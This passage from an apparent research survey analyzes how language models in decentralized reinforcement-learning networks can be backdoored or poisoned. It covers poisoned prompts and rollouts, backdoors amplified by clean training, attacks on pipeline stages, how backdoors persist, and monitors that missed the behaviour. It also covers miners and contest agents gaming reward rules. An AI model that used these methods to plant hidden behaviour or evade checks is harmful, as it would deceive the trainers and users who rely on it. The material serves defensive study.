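The backdoor also generalized better to new situations after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy example answers. When each method used 200 poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rate in a 3-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar agent and coding tasks was 82% after reinforcement learning and 39% after fine-tuning. Rando and Tramèr had similarly found that fine-tuning alone did not spread their backdoor to new topics.

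Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their long trigger is easier to detect than a single-word trigger, and that the method so far works only for making a model comply with harmful requests.

The result from Guo and colleagues doesn't contradict Sanderson and colleagues, who ruled out attacks through preference labels. Both papers assume a central trainer that generates its own responses on trusted machines, but Guo and colleagues let an attacker add prompts. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge the attacks by Blagoev and colleagues but set them aside because untrusted machines generate the responses in those attacks. Sanderson and colleagues' reassurance about GRPO therefore doesn't extend to networks in which outside workers submit rollouts.

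### Clean training can strengthen an existing backdoor

An attacker can also plant a backdoor before reinforcement learning starts, and reinforcement learning can then amplify it. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) added poisoned examples to the fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B, an open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial one. The examples taught the models to send questions to the attacker's server, which returned correct answers. Before reinforcement learning, the models contacted the server in at most 0.2% of their responses.

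The team then trained both models with GRPO on clean data and an unmodified reward. Responses that used the server were more often correct, so they got larger advantages and became more common. Without a trigger, the rate of server use on training problems reached nearly 100% for Qwen and 98% for Haiku in the main runs. When the team repeated the Haiku experiment with three random seeds, the rate reached 40% to 65%. On unfamiliar questions, it reached about 20% for Qwen and 13% for Haiku.

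The results differed clearly with and without the trigger, a standard instruction for multiple-choice questions that already appears in public training sets. On unfamiliar questions, Qwen's rate rose from about 1% to 30% with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. Haiku's rate reached about 73% with the trigger and 7% without it.

Trainers watching the reward curve would have seen improvement. In one Qwen run without a trigger, accuracy on the training problems rose from 44% to 97% as use of the server rose from 2% to 97%. Standard monitoring didn't help much either. A safety classifier flagged 13 of 409 sampled responses, but none of those 13 contacted the server. A language model asked to look for suspicious actions flagged 22 responses, one of them correctly.

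Amplification failed when the initial backdoor was too weak. In a second Qwen run with fewer poisoned examples, the behavior did not emerge after 600 steps of GRPO, possibly because it was sampled too rarely. Lai and colleagues' listed settings for Qwen give 64 responses per step, so a behavior with a probability of 0.1% would appear about once in 16 steps. At 0.001%, it would appear about once in 1,600 steps, and training might never reinforce it.

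A rollout worker could remove this limit by writing the rare behavior into its own submissions. The attack might even work without a dishonest worker if the network starts from a poisoned model, because honest workers would sample the behavior and submit it with an accurate reward. Lai and colleagues' version would work only if the workers' machines let the model reach the attacker's server.

The same experiments are also relevant to forged tool outputs. Lai and colleagues had the server attach a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, with a request to copy it. The trainer updated the model only on text the model wrote, but that text now included the recommendation. Mentions of the brand in answers to new questions about printers rose from 7% to 68% in 380 steps. When the server attached insecure code instead, the share of insecure answers to new coding prompts rose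 from 6% to 72%, counting only responses that did not use the server. The share stayed at 2% for an unpoisoned model.

A worker that runs the model's tools controls the same channel. But the evidence is indirect, because these models had already learned to consult the server, and Haiku refused to copy the advertisement.

### A worker who cannot choose the prompts

No published experiment appears to show an attacker planting a triggered backdoor solely by submitting rollouts for prompts that someone else chose. In existing work, the attacker has other powers.

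| Experiment | What the attacker supplies | Who generates the responses | Deliberate trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | Prompts and preference labels | Trainer | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | Prompts with correct answers | Trainer | Yes |
| Lai and colleagues | Earlier fine-tuning examples and a server | Trainer | In some runs |
| Blagoev and colleagues | Rollouts, and in one attack the choice of questions | Workers, including the attacker | No |

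Blagoev and colleagues came closest to planting a triggered backdoor with their false arithmetic, which appears only when a solution has to add or multiply 2 and 2. On held-out questions of that kind, the honest models' accuracy dropped sharply as the error spread. But the error can't occur in a solution without that calculation, so the attack didn't have to teach the model when to avoid it. The result is weak evidence that rollouts could tie an arbitrary behavior to an arbitrary trigger, and the attacker also chose the questions.

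In a network that assigns prompts, the trigger has to be something the prompts already contain. The "How" questions and the multiple-choice instruction show that such triggers can work in other kinds of attack, and an attacker could search a public dataset for candidates. Suppose a worker fills a quarter of the groups and tries to spread a trait by withholding rollouts, but only on prompts with the trigger. If the system assigns prompts at random, the worker also gets about a quarter of the triggered ones. By the earlier derivation, the effective reward is then

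$$\tilde r = \begin{cases} c + 0.25\,t & \text{with the trigger} \\ c & \text{without it} \end{cases}$$

up to a constant, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and $t$ is 1 for an answer with the trait. The incentive on triggered prompts is as strong as it would be in an attack on every prompt, but a rare trigger gives the policy fewer chances to learn. INTELLECT-2 used 256 prompts per step. If 2% of them contained the trigger, this worker would get one or two such prompts per step. It would need nearly 800 steps to submit 1,000 triggered groups, the number that Guo and colleagues' 200 prompts produced over five passes through the data. The comparison is rough, since the two attacks supply very different groups.

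Keeping the trait out of other answers may be harder. The same weights produce both kinds of answer, so a habit learned on triggered prompts can spread to other prompts. Before reinforcement learning, Lai and colleagues compared nine trigger phrases. With the best ones, the model contacted the server about 95% of the time when the phrase was present and 0% to 18% of the time when it was absent. With two medical phrases, the rate without the phrase was 28% to 29%. A worker could counteract this leakage by submitting, for ordinary prompts, wrong answers that have the trait and correct ones that lack it. Overdoing this would push the trait below its normal level, which would also change the model's ordinary behavior.

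A trigger that is common enough for the model to learn from is also more likely to appear in tests. A secret word would be much easier to hide, but a worker can't add one to an assigned prompt if validators check the prompt. The worker might be able to put the word into a tool's output, which the model would read before continuing. The prompt would still match the assigned one, and the model's replies should pass a check on token probabilities, as with other forged tool outputs. Apparently nobody has tried this attack.

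Guo and colleagues' backdoor needs harmful requests in the training prompts, and a set of math problems doesn't contain any. A worker on such a network could more plausibly target a coding habit or a style of reasoning. But SAPO lets each node choose its questions and supply the answer key, so an attacker's node could share poisoned prompts like those of Guo and colleagues, along with responses it had written itself.

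### Persistence after later training

Nobody seems to have tested whether a backdoor planted through rollouts would survive further training. Evidence from backdoors planted in other ways suggests that survival depends a lot on what the later training rewards.

Sanderson and colleagues planted their backdoor during supervised fine-tuning. When they poisoned 2% of the examples that teach refusal, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with the trigger. Clean training on human preferences then reduced the success rate to nearly zero, with either PPO or direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a reward model. This training rewarded harmless answers, so it weakened the backdoor even though the clean data did not contain the trigger.

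However, the backdoor was only dormant. Poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect on its own, but it revived the earlier backdoor in the larger models. Testing a backdoored model after clean training could therefore miss a backdoor that the network would still need to remove.

Training that rewards only task success may not remove a backdoor. The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived clean fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters when the attacker used the more effective of two poisoning methods. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), which studies software-engineering agents, suggests that survival also depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor. Even safety training doesn't always remove a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026),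 Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues planted one by altering weights, and it still succeeded about 60% of the time after safety training.

The closest evidence for behavior learned from rollouts comes from the false-arithmetic attack. In the published version of the experiment with a separate judge, the error spread until about iteration 50, then the honest models unlearned it. The judge rejected most of the poisoned answers, so training discouraged the error while the attacker was still submitting it. Training might correct a triggered backdoor less, because the trainer can penalize the behavior only on prompts where it appears.

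Guo and colleagues' backdoor also resisted a brief attempt at removal. They applied a defense that fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples while slightly disturbing its inputs. Afterward, the backdoor planted through reinforcement learning still succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23.5% for one planted through supervised fine-tuning with the same number of poisoned examples.

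## Power of rollout contributors compared with gradient contributors

A rollout worker sends text, and the trainer turns it into weight changes. In federated learning, participants compute the weight changes themselves, so a dishonest one can send any numbers. Comparing the two settings shows how much power an attacker loses when it can send only text.

### One false update among a hundred

Federated learning lets many devices, such as phones with a predictive keyboard, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to randomly selected devices. Each device returns an *update*, the difference between its newly trained weights and the ones it received. The server then adds the average update to the shared model.

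With plain averaging, a single participant can decide the outcome. Suppose 99 honest participants want to raise a certain weight by 1, and one attacker wants to lower it by 5. The attacker sends −599, because (99 − 599)/100 = −5, and it can do the same for every other weight. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works against any fixed weighted sum. If the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from the updates $V_i$, and participant $n$ wants the result to be $U$, it sends

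$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i<n} \lambda_i V_i\Big)$$

This attacker needs to know the honest updates. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) removed that requirement with an attack called *model replacement*. Late in training, honest updates point in different directions and roughly cancel out. An attacker who has trained a backdoored model $X$ sends $100(X - G)$, where $G$ is the current shared model. The server divides by 100, and the shared model becomes approximately $X$.

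In the paper's tests, one attacker in one round raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without harming the model's performance on its main task, though the backdoor gradually faded. Ordinary data poisoning, in which the attacker trains on false data but doesn't scale up its update, failed in the same test. Attackers who took part repeatedly also did much better with scaled updates. On an image task, controlling 1% of participants and scaling their updates worked as well as controlling 20% with data poisoning. On a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, 8 attackers using scaled updates were enough for a 50% success rate. For data poisoning, the paper's introduction gives the number needed as 400, but its results section gives it as 2.5% of participants, or about 2,000.

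A scaled update is unusually large, so the server can cap the length of each update. With a cap of 1, one participant in 100 can move the average by at most 0.01. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes how an attacker can adapt by training its backdoored model so that the scaled update stays just within the cap. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, which keeps only the update closest to its nearest neighbors. Krum tolerates $f$ attackers if there are more than $2f + 2$ participants, but it assumes that honest updates resemble one another. Updates from phones with very different data don't meet this assumption, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum made their attack stronger.

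### What limits a rollout

A rollout worker has no number to multiply by 100. In a batch of $B$ groups with $G$ rollouts each, the contribution of rollout $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{BG}\;\hat{A}_i\;\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_t w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_{i,t}$$

where $w_t$ is the token's weight after any ratio clipping, and is 1 if the trainer makes one update per batch and treats the rollouts as its own. The worker chooses the tokens, and it can influence the advantage by answering correctly or incorrectly. The trainer computes everything else.

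No advantage in a group of $G$ rollouts can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, so a single rollout's weight in the batch is at most 0.0086 in the 32 groups of 12 that Blagoev and colleagues used, and at most 0.00095 in INTELLECT-2's 256 groups of 16. The squared advantages in a group sum to at most $G$, so the average absolute advantage is at most 1, and a worker that fills a fraction $\alpha$ of the groups has a combined weight of at most $\alpha$. A federated participant with the same share has no limit on its weight unless the server adds one.

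A worker's share of the weight can still differ from its share of the update, because unlikely tokens produce larger gradients. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the policy's output scores has a length of at least about 1 for a very unlikely token and at most 0.14 for a token with a probability of 0.9. A crafted rollout full of unlikely tokens could therefore produce gradients roughly ten times as large per token as text to which the policy assigns high probability. How much of this difference remains in the gradients of the policy's parameters depends on the network.

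Clipping the overall gradient limits the size of a step but doesn't change the attacker's share of it. Adam, the optimizer Blagoev and colleagues used, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's typical recent size, so one step usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate.

### What the limits leave free

Blagoev and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002, so a weight would normally move by no more than about 0.0008 in 40 updates. These small changes were enough for nearly all of the honest models' answers to contain the inserted phrase, because the attacker could choose the direction of the steps and repeat them.

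Consistent pushes add up faster than random ones. Suppose honest training moves the policy toward or away from some habit at random, by about 0.1 per update, while an attacker moves it 0.01 toward the habit every time. After 100 updates, the attacker has contributed 1, and the random movements typically add up to about 1. After 10,000 updates, the attacker has contributed 100 and the random movements only about 10. This holds only if the habit doesn't reduce reward, because otherwise training on honest rollouts would move the policy away from it.

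An attacker working through rollouts needs time, while a federated attacker who scales its update by 100 can do in one round what would otherwise take about 100. The rollout worker also has to keep its submissions acceptable the whole time, and the trainer can read all of them. Many federated servers, by contrast, can't inspect individual updates because they use encryption to hide each participant's contribution.

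### When false data can replace a false gradient

These limits apply to each update but don't rule out reaching the same final model through data. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that the two kinds of attacker can be equally powerful. In the federated system they studied, each user fits a local model to their own data, and a penalty pulls the local models and a shared model toward each other.

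Their theorem says that an attacker can steer the shared model to a chosen target with a sequence of false gradients that settles down over time if and only if it can get arbitrarily close to that target with false data. It assumes that:

- each user's loss is convex, so it has no separate valleys for training to get stuck in;
- the learning rate is constant;
- a user who provides enough honest data always ends up with the local model that the data imply.

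The proof first replaces the false gradients with a false local model that has the same effect on the shared model, and then replaces that local model with data that produces it. For example, suppose the shared model is a single number, the average of ten local models. Nine honest users have so much data that their models stay at 1. An attacker who wants a shared value of 0 needs a local model of −9. The attacker can get this model by supplying enough examples that fit −9, since by the third assumption the system will learn whatever those examples imply.

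In one demonstration, an attacker used about 2,000 made-up images, against 60,000 honest ones, to make a shared classifier label each handwritten digit as the next one up. In linear regression, a single false example can steer the model, but its size has to grow with the number of users, so a simple outlier check could catch it.

The server in this theorem ignores any gradient that no local model could have produced, which can limit the gradient attacker. If the penalty is the squared distance between models, this rule excludes no gradients. If the penalty is the unsquared distance, each user's influence has a fixed maximum, and Farhadkhani and colleagues' gradient attack on the digit classifier failed in this case. GRPO's bound on advantages similarly prevents a worker from increasing its influence by making its data more extreme.

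The theorem doesn't cover language models. Farhadkhani and colleagues explain that deep networks generally don't satisfy the third assumption, partly because swapping neurons gives different weights that compute the same function, so data can't determine one correct set of weights. The result essentially applies to a network's last layer if the other layers are fixed, and only if the attacker can create inputs that produce any internal representation the attack needs.

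### Working backward from a gradient to data

Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested the idea on complete neural networks. Their attacker computes a harmful gradient, then adjusts the pixels of an image until training on it produces nearly the same gradient. Others had used this technique, *gradient inversion*, to reconstruct private training images. The attacker sees the current weights and makes new images for every update, but doesn't see the honest data in the batch.

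The team trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes gives 10% accuracy. With plain gradient descent and 1% poisoned images, the strongest attack made three of four runs diverge. Even a robust averaging method based on Krum did not reliably protect the model. When the strongest attack's images made up 5% of the batch, the method accepted about 91% of them, and accuracy fell drastically.

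The results with Adam allow the most direct comparison of the two kinds of contributor. At a share of 1%, false gradients reduced the classifier's accuracy to 10%, while poisoned images left it at 66.3% or 66.4%, compared with 67.1% without an attack. At a share of 20%, poisoned images lowered the classifier's best accuracy to between 61% and 63% and made training much slower. In this setting, requiring contributors to submit data instead of gradients removed most of an attacker's power to destroy the model.

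A rollout worker has some of the advantages that these experiments gave the attacker, but not all of them.

| Condition in the gradient inversion experiments | Position of a rollout worker |
|---|---|
| Attacker sees the current weights | Mostly the same, though the trainer may be a few updates ahead |
| Attacker makes new data for every update | Same |
| Attacker can adjust inputs by small amounts | No, because text consists of separate tokens |
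| Attacker can choose any label | Partly, because the worker can answer correctly or incorrectly but the reward rule decides the score |
| Training uses plain gradient descent in the most damaging cases | Not in the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues, which used Adam |

### Steering weights with text

The biggest obstacle seems to be that words can't be adjusted slightly. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) had earlier made a classifier mislabel one chosen image by slightly altering 0.1% of its training images. It matched the direction of the gradients and ignored their size. This search relies on changing pixels by tiny amounts, so it doesn't work directly on text, where there is nothing halfway between two words.

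*Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by replacing each token with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, adjusting the probabilities until the gradient points the right way, and then sampling actual tokens. The method was meant to let dataset owners detect whether someone had trained on their data. Models with up to 1.4 billion parameters learned a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data and the poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The test for success was lenient, since it only checked whether the secret tokens were among the model's most likely predictions. The method does not require the poisoned text to be readable, so a check on token likelihoods would probably reject it as a rollout.

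Readable text can also steer weights precisely. In *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target*, Thrush, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to paraphrase Wikipedia articles, rewarding each paraphrase for its estimated effect on another model that would train on it. After training on the paraphrases, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, had a QR code in a 21-by-21 patch of its output weights. The method worked only when the estimate took Adam into account, and failed with plain gradient descent. Adam, which prevented collapse in the image experiments, evidently doesn't prevent precise steering.

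However, the paraphrasing model supplied all of GPT-2's training data in that stage, and nobody compared its texts with honest answers to the same prompts. A GRPO attacker that fills a group with half correct and half wrong answers pushes the policy along the difference between their average gradients. The attacker would have to find two sets of texts for which this difference points in the desired direction, and the correct set would still have to earn full reward. No published experiment appears to have tried gradient inversion under these conditions.

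For many goals, an attacker wouldn't need gradient inversion, because writing a phrase into a correct answer already produces a gradient toward that phrase. Inversion would matter more to a saboteur, or to someone who wanted to plant a behavior without showing it in any rollout. The evidence that false data can wreck a network comes from small image classifiers, and the failure with Adam makes it doubtful that a small share of rollouts could do the same to a language model.

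### A participant who holds part of the model

An attacker can also have direct control over only some of the weights. Models too large for one machine are often split into *stages*, each with several consecutive layers. Each machine holds one stage and passes its results to the next. In the April 2026 attack by Ersoy and colleagues, one participant controlled the second of four stages in a 1-billion-parameter model and never saw the text the model read or wrote.

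Before the shared training began, the attacker trained its own copy of the public starting model to answer harmful requests when a trigger word was present. It changed only the layers it would later control and recorded how their weights differed from the originals. During the shared training, which used financial questions and answers, it added a tenth of that difference to those layers every 25 updates, ten times in all.

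The finished model gave unsafe answers to 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% for a model trained without an attacker. The loss on financial questions hardly changed. After further safety training, the backdoor still worked more than 60% of the time. When the attacker instead added the whole difference at the start, safety training erased the backdoor. Gradual insertion may make the backdoor more durable, but timing could also explain the result, because the one-time change came before all of the financial training.

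This participant is closer in power to a federated attacker than to a rollout worker. It changes the weights directly, and no other participant's contribution dilutes those changes. A rollout worker can affect every layer of the model, but only through the gradients computed from its text. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, though Ersoy and colleagues expect the attack to work in reinforcement learning too.

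### Share or number of poisoned samples

Research on supervised training suggests that growing a network often won't protect it from an attacker, because the attacker's influence can depend on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and used poisoned documents to teach them to write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough but 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples.

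This can happen because, with a learning rate of $\eta$ and batches of $B$ documents, each poisoned document moves the weights by about $\eta/B$ times its gradient, so $N$ of them contribute $N\eta/B$ in total. Adding clean documents makes training longer but doesn't reduce this sum. Clean documents that don't contain the trigger also do little to counter what the model learns from the poisoned ones. This calculation leaves out forgetting, and Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened a backdoor.

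The number of poisoned samples needed to install a backdoor varies a lot. *MetaBackdoor* (2026), which uses input length as the trigger, achieved an average success rate of 91% with 90 poisoned samples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to leak a user's passwords and keys once the system date reached a certain year. In 161 training runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, but it became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models almost never misbehaved without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when poisoned examples were the majority.

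*Pick Your Poison* (2026) also reports that success rates ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples the attacker used, with their number and everything else held fixed. Any minimum number of poisoned examples is therefore specific to an attack, and a test with randomly chosen examples can make a model look safer than it is.

Blagoev and colleagues concluded instead that, in GRPO, the share of malicious rollouts matters and the number of participants doesn't. Their results suggest that the number of poisoned rollouts doesn't fully explain an attack's success either. With a quarter of each group poisoned, the phrase attack succeeded within 20 iterations, or after at most 1,920 poisoned rollouts. With one in twelve rollouts poisoned, the attacker would have submitted 3,200 poisoned rollouts over 100 iterations, the length of the main experiments, but the attack had very little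 success.

Unlike the supervised attacks, that attack had no trigger and was horizontal. Without a trigger, every honest answer that lacked the phrase worked against the attack. Because it was horizontal, honest successes in the same group reduced the advantage of the poisoned answers. Neither disadvantage fully applies to a worker that fills its own groups and targets prompts with a trigger. Blagoev and colleagues' vertical attack lost little of its effect at lower shares, and Guo and colleagues' 200 poisoned prompts worked about as well in large training sets as in small ones. The number of poisoned groups may therefore matter more than their share in networks like INTELLECT-2, though nobody has tested this with a worker that supplies less than 1% of the rollouts.

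Souly and colleagues found that an attack needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same batch. They suggest that a model has to take a certain number of separate training steps on poisoned data before it learns the behavior. If this also holds for reinforcement learning, a small worker that stays for a long time could be as dangerous as a large one that appears briefly. A worker in INTELLECT-2 that submitted one group per step would have supplied only 0.4% of each batch, but after 250 steps it would have influenced 250 batches.

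## Workers who game the payment rules

A worker can bias the policy without meaning to. If a network pays for something it can count, such as rollouts, workers look for the cheapest way to produce more of it. Their shortcuts change the text the policy learns from. grail-v0 is the best-documented case, because Templar Research published its payment formula and described the cheating it saw.

### Payment by the fourth power

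Bittensor pays participants in newly issued tokens. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) reports that each subnet has at most 256 participants and that 41% of its tokens go to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. Validators score the miners, and these scores determine each miner's share of the miners' 41%.

In grail-v0, the score depended on how many valid rollouts a miner submitted in a window. If miner $i$ submitted $c_i$ of them, its share of the total and its score were

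$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w_i \propto s_i^4$$

Templar Research chose the fourth power to make miners compete on speed and to stop them from spreading their work over several identities. A miner that produces half of all rollouts under one identity scores $0.5^4 = 0.0625$. If it splits that output evenly between two identities, each scores $0.25^4 \approx 0.0039$, for a total of 0.0078, or one eighth as much. An even split among $k$ identities divides the total score by $k^3$.

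The loss in tokens also depends on how much other miners produce, because all miners share a fixed amount. The table shows the pay for a miner who produces half of the output.

| Who produces the other half | Share of pay with one identity | Share of pay with two identities |
|---|---|---|
| One rival | 50% | 11% |
| Five equal rivals | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Fifty equal rivals | 99.999% | 99.99% |

Splitting into multiple identities always lowers a miner's pay when it has any competition, as Templar Research intended, but a dominant miner loses very little and might accept that loss as insurance against a ban. With five equal rivals, a miner that lost one of its two identities would still earn 89% of the pay through the other.

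The formula also rewards miners for merging. Two independent miners who each produce a quarter of the output would score eight times as much if they submitted everything under one name and shared the proceeds. Validators would see them as a single miner.

### A few miners supply most of the data

The top miner in grail-v0 produced more than 7,000 rollouts per window, about 55 times as many as the standard software produced on one A100. Scores scale with the fourth power of that count, so the miner's score would be about nine million times as high. If one such miner competed with 100 miners running the standard setup, it would supply 35% of the rollouts and earn more than 99.99% of the pay, leaving the others little reason to stay.

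Templar Research presents the high output as a success, since it wanted miners to improve their software and add hardware. But it also lets one participant greatly influence the policy. Under this payment rule, one miner could reach the 25% malicious share in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments through ordinary competition. Templar Research calculated its training accuracy from roughly 7,000 rollouts per window (16 answers to each of about 440 prompts), and the top miner could produce about that many alone. The scores that set a miner's pay also determine whether the trainer trusts that miner's rollouts, which gives large miners a further advantage.

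This concentration matters even if the largest miner is honest. To reach such speeds, a miner probably has to write its own generation software, which may round numbers or sample tokens slightly differently from the standard version. Any such difference would affect 35% of the data in the example above, compared with 1% if 100 miners contributed equally. Templar Research acknowledges that pushing miners for maximum output could encourage "overly aggressive sampling strategies" and make training less stable.

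### Cheaper ways to make a rollout

The miners who wrote their answers with a smaller model saved time because they could run the finished text through the assigned model in a single fast pass, which was enough to produce a valid proof.

If the whole group comes from the smaller model, the policy doesn't simply copy that model, because habits common to its correct and wrong answers tend to cancel out. The policy instead learns what distinguishes the correct answers from the wrong ones, which may not be what it most needs to learn. A smaller model also solves fewer hard problems, so more of its groups contain only failures and provide no training signal.

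Other miners changed the first few tokens of an answer to include a shortcut or the solution itself. The assigned model continued from the altered opening and, with little left to work out, wrote much shorter answers. Shorter answers take less time, so a miner can submit more of them. If this doubled a small miner's output, the miner's score would rise about sixteenfold.

A policy that learns from such answers may start to state a result immediately, but nobody gives it the solution outside training, so it would be guessing. If every answer in a group contains the leaked solution, all of them are correct and the trainer discards the group. The miner could still earn its tokens, because the score counts valid rollouts even if the trainer doesn't use them. A mixed group would do more damage, because the altered answers succeed while some of the honest attempts fail, so training favors skipping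 the reasoning. grail-v0's group ranking would also favor mixed groups.

Templar Research responded by testing whether the tokens' probabilities fit the assigned model. It doesn't report how many altered rollouts reached the trainer or how far they moved the policy. It also lists speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token, as an unsolved problem. Exact speculative decoding produces text with the same distribution as the larger model's own, but a miner could save more computation by accepting drafts too readily.

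Workers may take the shortcut of ending answers early, as INTELLECT-2 (Jaghouar et al.) anticipated. The effect on the policy depends on where they stop. If a worker cuts off an answer before the final result, the answer earns no reward, and training discourages stopping there. If the worker cuts it off after the result but before the model has checked its work, the answer keeps its task reward, and the policy could learn to stop checking.

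INTELLECT-2 requires the stop token to have a probability of at least 0.1, which still leaves a worker some freedom over when to stop. Where the probability is 0.11, a dishonest worker could stop every time instead of about one time in nine, as an honest worker would.

Payment per rollout also gives miners a reason to withhold some rollouts. Suppose half of the model's answers take 200 tokens and half take 1,000. An honest miner generates an average of 600 tokens per answer. A miner that abandons every answer still unfinished after 200 tokens makes an average of two attempts per submitted answer, which takes 400 tokens. It can therefore submit 50% more answers for the same number of generated tokens, and if the miner is small, its score rises about fivefold. Every answer it submits is still a complete, genuine sample from the right model.

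This miner only wants to save time, but the trainer never receives a long answer from it. The policy therefore gets no penalty for long failures and no reinforcement for problems it can solve only with long answers. This wouldn't necessarily make the policy more concise. When Zhou and colleagues dropped unfinished answers from training, their policy produced more and more of them. Nobody appears to have reported this behavior among paid miners, and it would be hard to notice from the submissions alone.

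### What a ban costs

In grail-v0, a miner that failed the proof of computation received a ban of about two hours, or 20 windows. Whether this deters cheating depends on how much the shortcut earns and how often validators catch it. Suppose a shortcut multiplies a miner's pay by $m$, and validators catch the miner with probability $d$ in each window. A miner they catch loses that window's pay and the next 20 windows' pay. Compared with an honest miner, its average pay is

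$$\frac{m(1-d)}{1+20d}$$

Cheating is profitable if this is above 1, which happens when

$$d < \frac{m-1}{m+20}$$

If a shortcut doubled a miner's output and pay were proportional to rollouts, $m$ would be 2, and cheating would stop being profitable once validators caught it in 4.5% of windows. With the fourth power, $m$ is about 16 for a small miner, and validators would have to catch it in 42% of windows. The formula that discourages split identities therefore makes other kinds of cheating much more tempting. The real deterrent is probably stronger than calculated here, because grail-v0 gave more weight to miners with a consistent record, and a ban could damage that record.

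Validators checked only some miners and some of their rollouts, so even a perfect test would not catch every cheat. The test of token probabilities sometimes flagged honest work, so Templar Research banned a miner only if a significant fraction of its sampled rollouts failed in the same window. A miner that cheated on a small part of its output might never reach that threshold. If it raised its output by 10%, its score would rise by about 46%.

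INTELLECT-2 was stricter. One rejected file cost its sender a deposit and its place in the pool. Jaghouar and colleagues argue that random checks encourage honesty in every file, because workers don't know which ones a validator will examine. If a file earns $R$, cheating on it saves $S$, and detection brings a further penalty $P$, cheating is unprofitable when

$$d\,(R+P) > S$$

If validators catch one false file in ten and cheating saves half of a file's pay, the penalty $P$ has to exceed four files' pay, on top of the pay lost for the false file. Expulsion adds the worker's future earnings to $P$, but only if the worker can't easily return under a new identity. Strict penalties also put honest workers at risk. Jaghouar and colleagues had workers compare checksums partly because a node with a corrupted copy of the weights could lose its deposit without having cheated.

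Bittensor pays miners in tokens, but they pay for electricity and hardware in ordinary money. A fall in the token's price therefore reduces what a miner loses by being banned, but not what it saves by cheating. A halving in December 2025 reduced the supply of new tokens (Fortune, 2025). When Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026, the token's price fell 15% before partly recovering, according to The Block.

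Miners may also doubt that honest work will continue to pay, and a miner who expects payments to stop soon has little to lose from a ban. For example, Covenant's founder accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of suspending payments to its subnets. Steeves replied that he had no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

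### Gaming in other token networks

Miners on other subnets have found different shortcuts. In *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism*, Schilbe describes his team's Bittensor contest to find the best AI shopping agent. Within weeks, the leading entries were matching each query to a stored product number instead of shopping. They scored above 90%, sometimes giving the single word "Processing" as their reasoning. After the team began blocking answers written plainly in the code, some miners hid them with a simple cipher. Schilbe doesn't blame the miners, writing that "we gave them the problem of getting the highest score".

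The team added a second round with problems that no participant had seen, and a separate model that lowers the score of agents that show little reasoning. In the first three contests, agents that did well on the public problems generally did well on the hidden ones, and the team removed some entries with memorized answers. This is the operator's own account of a short period, so it is stronger evidence that participants cheated than that the changes worked.

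The contest picked a winner and did not train a shared model on the agents' answers. In a rollout network, the trainer would have learned from those answers, since a correct answer with one word of reasoning can earn full reward. Fresh problems would also help in a rollout network, and a program can generate them, as with the puzzles in the SAPO experiment. But fresh problems prevent only memorization, so a miner can still take shortcuts on a problem it has never seen.

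Templar, a pretraining network from the same developers as grail, pays for weight updates instead of rollouts. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes its payment system, Gauntlet, which was used to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Validators first filter participants by reliability and synchronization, then estimate the model's loss before and after applying each update. This measures usefulness more directly than counting rollouts does.

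Miners can still try to collect payment for someone else's work. According to Learn Bittensor, an educational site, lazy miners on this subnet copy other miners' updates. Validators check whether each update fits the data assigned to that miner and penalize copiers heavily. They also give lower scores to updates that help only on the miner's own data. Some validators have also copied published scores instead of evaluating miners, because they earn more when their scores agree with those of other validators.

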